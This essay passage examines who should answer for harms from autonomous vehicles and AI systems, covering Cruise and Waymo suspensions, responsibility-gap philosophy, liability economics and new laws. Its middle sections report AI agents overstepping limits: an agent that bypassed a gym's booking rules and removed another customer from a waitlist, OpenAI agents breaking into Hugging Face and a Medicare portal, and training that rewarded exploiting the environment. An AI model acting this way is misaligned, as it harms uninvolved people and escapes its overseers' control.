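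The ban gives Waymo a reason to solve that problem because, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, it will remain until the company corrects the faults. The ban also leaves the rest of the service running. Three years earlier, the DMV acted far more broadly against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test without drivers. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

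The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play all of it in several meetings, but that bad internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. The employees hadn't mentioned it aloud.

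The suspension therefore penalised Cruise for both the crash and how it reported the crash. The fines that followed were mostly for the reporting. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. Punishing concealment separately helps to offset the incentive to hide crashes.

The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads immediately, but it didn't change what they would do after hitting somebody. A software recall of 950 cars in November 2023 made them stay still after more kinds of collision. There was little chance to see whether the correction worked in normal service, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides for the public.

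### How far the comparison extends to language models

Waymo didn't need to notify any owners about its recall because it owned every affected car. AI developers have similar control over chatbots that run on their own servers, as OpenAI showed when it rolled back GPT-4o. They have only partial control over products that other companies build on their models, and none over models that people have downloaded. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model can't list the people who are running it.

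Observation is a bigger obstacle. A car passes a bus in public, in front of other people's cameras, whereas a chatbot gives bad advice in a private conversation, and often only the developer or deployer could count such answers across all users. Agents that act on other people's systems are more like cars, since they can leave traces that outsiders can find, as they did on the German programmers' wiki. Even so, Austin's buses had cameras for weeks before anyone checked the footage for Waymos.

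The school bus rule is also unusually clear. Anyone who watches the video can tell whether the car broke it, and engineers can test a new version in the same situation. Some rules for AI systems are nearly as clear, such as a ban on using a password without permission or on editing a photograph to undress a real person. Much of what people want from a chatbot is harder to judge. Two doctors may disagree about whether an answer to a worried patient was too cautious, so a regulator could not simply check that the number of violations had fallen.

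Waymo's cars kept breaking a clear, simple rule for months after the first fix, even though one company controlled all the cars and two federal agencies were investigating. A language model handles a far wider range of requests, so a developer that has corrected one kind of failure should expect to find variants of it.

American chatbots generally need no permit that a regulator could withdraw. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT had a similar effect to withdrawing a permit, but it relied on data protection law and stopped the whole service. The DMV's permits specify where Waymo's cars may drive, so it could ban them from freeways and still allow them on city streets. A permit for AI agents could similarly specify which tools they may use. After an unauthorised payment, for example, a regulator could suspend an agent's access to bank accounts but still let it draft emails.

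## Who should answer for a model's outputs?

When a Waymo passes a school bus, there is little doubt that the company should answer for it, because it controls both the car and its software. With most AI products, a developer, a deployer and a user share control, and each can blame the other two after an accident. The choice of whom to penalise affects whether the system gets corrected as well as whether the outcome is fair, because a penalty does little good if it falls on someone who couldn't have changed what the system did.

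### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think nobody can fairly answer for what certain machines do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it, which means knowing roughly what it will do and being able to make it act differently. But a machine that learns follows rules that its makers didn't write and often can't read. Matthias argues that if neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control the machine, neither is responsible for what it does, and the machine can't be responsible either. He thought we could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

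Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon that picks its own targets kills people who have surrendered, it seems unfair to punish the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without predicting it in detail. A driver who shuts their eyes is responsible for hitting someone, even though they didn't know whom they would hit. Companies that deploy chatbots know that language models invent facts, so an airline can expect some wrong answers about fares even if it can't say which. This reply works less well for new kinds of harm. Few people would have predicted in 2025 that AI agents would take over a German programmers' wiki to swap answers.

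Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues instead that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not the machine's complexity. People can decide in advance who will answer for a system, and refuse to use it if nobody will.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias treated several separate problems as one. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next accident. A remedy for one problem may leave the others in place. Air Canada, for example, paid Jake Moffatt but never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

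Compensation doesn't require blame, as strict liability shows. Matthias's gap is much more serious in criminal law, which usually requires intention. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore explains that prosecutors there would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access to a computer. That could be difficult if a model broke in on its own.

### Blaming the nearest person

People sometimes blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over the system but absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that made it.

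One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over at the hardest moment.

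The clearest example on the road is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber could have planned for that far more easily than she could have overcome it.

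The Waymo worker in Michigan who wrongly answered "No" to a car's query about a school bus could end up in the same position. So could office workers who have to approve an AI agent's actions. An employee with 400 actions to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If one is disastrous, the record will show that the employee approved it, though the company that set the quota had more power to prevent it.

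### Tests for placing responsibility

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a fault in a model causes $50,000 of harm a year to one company's customers. Its 10,000 customers could prevent the harm by each spending $20 worth of time checking answers, a total of $200,000. The company could add a filter for $15,000, or the developer could retrain the model for $400,000. The company should pay for the harm, since that gives it a reason to buy the filter. But if 100 companies use the same model and have the same problem, the harm comes to $5 million and the filters would cost $1.5 million. Retraining the model for $400,000 is now the cheapest remedy, so the developer should pay.

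Asking who controlled the faulty layer often gives the same answer as asking who controlled the cheapest safeguard, and it requires fewer estimates. If a line in a deployer's system prompt caused the error, the deployer should answer for it, and if the fault was in the weights, the developer should. But the two tests can disagree. A deployer may control the cheapest safeguard and have no reason to think it necessary, because only the developer has seen the test results.

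A company that knew about a danger and carried on is more at fault than one that could not have known. But if only actual knowledge counted, companies would have an incentive not to look for dangers, so courts in most legal systems also consider what a company should have known.

Profit and ability to pay are weaker guides to who could have prevented the harm. If a rich company with no control over the fault is held liable, it can only pay for the harm, while the party that could fix the fault has no reason to. Still, it seems fair that whoever gains from a risky product should bear its losses, and this also makes its price reflect the harm it does. Victims also need a defendant with money or insurance.

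### A place in a gym class

In August 2026 an Australian known only as Andrew told the country's ABC News that he had asked an AI agent to book his morning gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent got round the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent moved him from fourth to third by removing another customer, and when he told it to put that person back, it replied that it couldn't.

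The story rests largely on Andrew's account. He works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted him. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, based public advice on the report, and the case is simple enough to show how the tests work.

Andrew, the **user**, didn't ask the agent to remove anybody, and he tried to reverse the removal. His first request was harmless. His second deserved more thought, because a person moves up a waiting list only when somebody ahead of them leaves it. He also let the agent act without his approval, though reviewing that one action would have taken him a few seconds. ASD (2026) advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks, avoid granting them broad access, and review what they do, especially where other users could be affected. Andrew had some control and gained a slightly better place in the queue,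 but he had little reason to know that the agent could cancel a stranger's booking.

No company was clearly the **deployer**. Andrew was running OpenClaw, free software that connects a model of the user's choice to websites, calendars and email, so he was largely his own deployer. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model powerful tools without strong guardrails. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the same thing could happen with any such software. That may be true, but his project still shares responsibility. The software could ask for confirmation by default before changing another person's booking, which would protect every user who kept the setting. However, a project that gives its software away has little income to pay victims.

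A company that had sold Andrew the assistant as a service would have been the obvious party to hold responsible. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a guide by another Australian law firm, explains why such a company could not easily have avoided liability. Employers generally don't have to pay for what an employee does "on a frolic of their own", and the same is broadly true when a human agent exceeds their authority. But AI agents are computer systems, not employees or agents in the legal sense, so Mallesons advises companies to assume that they will be liable for whatever their AI agents do.

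The **developer** was reportedly Anthropic, since Andrew was using Claude, but nobody has said which model he used, so it is hard to judge the developer's share of responsibility. Steinberger said the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do such things. Anthropic may already have corrected the fault if Andrew was using an older model, but if he was using the newest, its training had failed. Either way, Anthropic couldn't see the gym's rules, but it could have known of the general danger, because agents' tendency to find loopholes is well documented. It also had far more money than anyone else involved, and fixing its model would protect people on every website.

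The **booking site** could have prevented the removal most easily. According to Shafiabady, its software reportedly didn't check who was cancelling a booking. Adding this check is routine and would stop people as well as AI agents. The gym and its software supplier also owed the displaced customer a waiting list that worked. Still, a site's weak security doesn't excuse whoever exploits it. If websites were held solely responsible, every small business would need to defend itself against agents that can search for weaknesses much faster than people can.

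Who should answer depends on which future harm one wants to prevent. The software supplier can best prevent a repeat at this gym, while Anthropic and OpenClaw can best prevent the same behaviour elsewhere. The displaced customer should be able to ask the gym for the place back without having to work out who was responsible. Nobody would sue over one place on a waiting list, so the threat of liability was probably irrelevant here. Andrew reportedly had his agent write to the supplier about the flaw, which was more useful.

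### When the developer is also the user

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and only user of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so under all the tests, it should answer for what they did. The remaining dispute is about how much OpenAI knew.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports, citing OpenAI's own technical account, that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also got into other companies' systems.

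Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the worst of the intrusion to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI wrote to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. It has since admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

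Hugging Face's systems must have had weaknesses for the agents to exploit, and fixing them was its job. But it would be odd to call Hugging Face the party that could most easily have prevented the harm when OpenAI could have paused its own test in June.

The intrusion into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics raises the question of what a developer owes the victims once it discovers such an incident. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into the portal and retrieved data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

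OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 of the 83 days that passed before it sent the email. The matter may have seemed less urgent because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia is responsible for that delay and for the flaw in its portal, but not for the 83 days before anyone told it about the intrusion.

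The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, reached a similar view. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also observed that developers can see more of their models' capabilities and risks than anyone else, which is an argument for judging them by a stricter standard of knowledge.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's proposed "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm. Prosecutors would have to show only that the company had failed to take reasonable steps against a break-in, not that anyone there had intended one. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise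 developers for not reporting incidents quickly, which is more directly relevant to the 83 days.

Legal academics quoted in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* generally welcomed the idea. But Michael Duffy of Monash University expected it would be hard to prove that a harm was foreseeable, which is a version of Matthias's problem. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought civil penalties would be much more useful. He compared the plan with workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges.

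### Who should pay for a hallucination?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to work out more exactly when responsibility should move from one party to another. It compares two rules for cases where a doctor, lawyer or other professional, such as an architect, relies on an AI's advice. Under one, the professional, called the "operator", pays for any harm to a client. Under the other, the developer pays if the professional followed the AI's advice and it was wrong.

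The professional chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as prescribing a familiar drug or operating. Operating harms the patient if the circumstances are bad, which has probability q. The AI is reliable with probability ρ, and its advice is then correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. A surgeon who acts on favourable advice without checking it therefore harms a patient with probability

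q × (1 − ρ) / 2

because the circumstances must be bad, the AI must be hallucinating and the coin must land on "operate". The surgeon can also pay to check the advice. If a check exposes a hallucination with probability m, checking multiplies the risk by 1 − m.

Suppose half of all patients are unsuitable for the operation. A successful operation is worth 40 to the surgeon, while a harmful one does 100 in damage to the patient and 20 to the surgeon's reputation. A check costs 4 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table shows the results at three levels of reliability. The last column assumes the developer has not yet improved the system.

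| Reliability of the AI (ρ) | What the surgeon does if liable | Patients harmed if the surgeon is liable | Patients harmed if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never operates | 0% | 22.5% |
| 50% | Checks favourable advice before operating | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | Follows favourable advice without checking | 5% | 5% |

When the developer is liable, the surgeon in this example never checks the AI's output, because the developer will pay for most of the damage. If the AI is 50% reliable, harm becomes five times as common. The developer would have to raise reliability to 90% to bring the rate of harm back to 2.5%.

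At 80% reliability, checking the system's output is no longer worth the cost, even for a surgeon who is liable for mistakes. Making the surgeon liable then doesn't lead to more care, and it removes the developer's reason to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues assume that buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer can't charge more for a better system. If it isn't liable for harm either, it invests nothing. A liable developer keeps investing until a further gain in reliability costs more than it saves in damages. In the example, each percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.25 per patient.

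The operator should be liable only when liability leads to useful checking. As the technology improves, checking matters less, so responsibility should move to the developer.

Harm can rise as a system becomes more reliable. In the example, the surgeon stops checking once reliability passes 75%, so patients come to more harm with the 80% system than with the 50% one. With these numbers, the extra harm is outweighed because the surgeon saves the cost of checks and performs more useful operations. But De Chiara and colleagues find other cases in which a better system leads users to stop checking when it is still worthwhile. Better human checkers can also weaken a liable developer's incentive to improve reliability. If surgeons caught 80% of hallucinations, an extra percentage point of reliability would save the developer only 0.05.

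Reputation complicates the comparison. A surgeon with a lot of reputation to lose may check the AI carefully even when the developer pays, sometimes more carefully than is worthwhile. Another may avoid the AI altogether, knowing they would be tempted not to check it and that their reputation would suffer if they didn't.

A compromise is to make the developer pay only if the professional checked the advice. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leaves even fewer situations in which operators alone should be liable. But a court would have to know whether the professional really checked, and a ticked box is weak evidence of that.

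The conclusion depends heavily on buyers being unable to judge accuracy. If independent tests let hospitals compare systems, developers would have a commercial reason to improve them, and the case for making developers liable would be weaker. The paper is also theoretical and has no data on how professionals behave. Its argument applies better to a surgeon than to an airline, which can't have an employee check every chatbot answer but can test the chatbot beforehand.

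### What courts and lawmakers have decided

Courts have mostly held companies to what their AI systems tell the public. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers elsewhere take it seriously. The law firm Mallesons, which knew of no Australian case about AI agents, relies on it in its advice.

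German courts have been at least as strict. In February 2024 a regional court in Kiel ruled against the operator of a business information website whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator blamed an automated process, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to use that process. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok's account on X falsely claimed that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. xAI was both developer and deployer, so the order doesn't show which of the two should answer when they are separate companies.

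California has dealt with Air Canada's type of argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law only partly closes Matthias's gap, because it doesn't decide who should pay. Defendants can still argue that their system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault.

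The European Union has gone further in making developers pay. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, including those caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply a security update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them.

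Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. It therefore would not have helped Moffatt or the customer who lost a place at the gym. Hugging Face and Services Australia could not use it either, because only individuals can claim.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to cover more kinds of harm. It would have made it easier for victims to sue a careless developer or deployer, partly by letting courts presume a link between the carelessness and what the AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. De Chiara and colleagues think the withdrawal added to the ambiguity of EU law, since claims outside the Product Liability Directive still depend largely on national rules.

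The United States had no general federal law on AI liability as of August 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main AI-specific federal law so far. Congress was still divided over whether technology companies owe their users a duty of care. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion, so existing consumer, privacy or computer crime laws may be tested first.

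Two Senate bills from 2025 differ sharply on developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems, and make deployers liable if they substantially changed or misused one. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer from many lawsuits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use its AI, as long as the developer published certain technical details about the system.

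De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that the RISE Act's protection for developers makes sense only if professionals check the advice and can tell an accurate system from a poor one. The disclosure requirement could help them tell the difference, but only if the documents contain measurements that a doctor or hospital can use. People will check the advice less as systems improve, which will make the protection harder to justify.

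State laws may not settle the matter either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful or in conflict with federal policy.

### Deployer, developer, user or all three

The case for holding only the deployer responsible is that victims can easily identify it. A bereaved passenger who gets a wrong answer from an airline's AI knows which airline gave it but doesn't know who trained the model. The deployer also chose to use AI for that task, knows its customers and can require the developer, by contract, to compensate it. Such contracts can work well. Microsoft, for example, has promised to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over material its AI generates. But a small business has little power to negotiate with a large developer, and may have to accept terms that leave it with all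 the risk even though it can't retrain the model.

Others would put most of the burden on developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University whom Axios interviewed, thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to take primary responsibility, though hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. She doesn't think the opacity of AI systems rules this out, because a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light without examining its software. The objection is that a developer can't know every setting in which others will use its model. If it had to pay for the harm in all of them, it might forbid useful applications, and deployers would have less reason to be careful. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that American courts probably won't hold AI makers liable without proof of negligence, at least if judges see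 AI as socially useful.

Shared liability is meant to match each party's payment to its part in the harm. Suppose an agent's mistake causes $100,000 of damage, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the user. If the deployer is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the victim gets $70,000. If the victim can collect everything from any of them, as under the EU directive, the developer may have to pay the full $100,000 and then try to recover $10,000 from the user. This protects the victim but makes the richest defendant pay for other people's carelessness. Courts also have to work out the percentages, which takes expert witnesses and time.

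Most people agree that somebody who deliberately uses an AI system to hurt others should answer for it. If Andrew had told his agent to throw a rival out of the class, he would have been to blame whatever software he used. But the company can also be at fault when the misuse is easy to foresee and prevent. When users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, for example, xAI could have blocked the requests for everyone at once. The argument for blaming only the user is much stronger when the request looked ordinary, or when the user worked hard to get round the safeguards.

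These positions conflict less if the company that pays the victim doesn't have to bear the final cost. The victim could claim from the company they dealt with, and that company could then recover the money from whoever controlled the faulty layer. Moffatt would still have a simple case, and a developer whose weights were at fault would still face pressure. This approach depends on fair contracts and good records, though, and it offers less to someone who never dealt with any of the companies.

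### Open weights and chains of agents

Correcting a model is much harder once its weights are published. Axios describes a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud company's servers and harms another company. The business chose the task and the tools, so it is the natural party to answer first. The cloud company may know nothing about the agent, but its share of the responsibility grows if it is warned and keeps the agent running. The model's developer can't correct the business's copy or even see it.

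A developer that publishes a model's weights has its last chance to prevent harm before release, so it should be judged on the decision to release them. It should have tested for foreseeable dangers, including that others would train the safeguards away if this was known to be cheap. Anyone who removes the safeguards takes on much of the responsibility. The EU directive likewise treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, but a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable.

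If a person with no savings runs a free model through a free agent program at home and it harms someone, a court may easily decide who was at fault, but the victim will still get nothing. Regulators couldn't enforce compulsory insurance on someone they didn't know about. A public compensation fund could pay the victim, but it would give the person running the model no reason to take more care.

When a request passes through a chain of agents, it is hard to find the mistake. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to see whether a hotel can take them a day early. The assistant asks a travel company's agent to move the booking, and that agent tells the hotel's agent that the guest must have a room. The hotel's agent then cancels somebody else's reservation. Each message was only slightly stronger than the one before, and no company saw all of them. Such chains are unreliable even when each agent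 is good. If each of five agents handles its part correctly 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of requests will go wrong.

The guest who lost the room should be able to claim from the hotel, which promised the room and gave its agent permission to cancel bookings. The hotel could then use the messages to show that the travel company had turned a question into a demand. Without those records, the hotel would have to bear the whole loss, so it has good reason to keep logs and to require a person's approval before its agent cancels a booking at another agent's request.

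Outsiders are in a weaker position because they may not know which company's agent harmed them. The moderator who cleaned up the German wiki could identify the agents only by the names they had chosen. A rule that everyone must answer for the agents they start, and for any agents those start, would at least give such people someone to pursue. Few websites can trace an agent to its owner today, so enforcing the rule would require a way to do so, through either a register or a legal entity of the agent's own.
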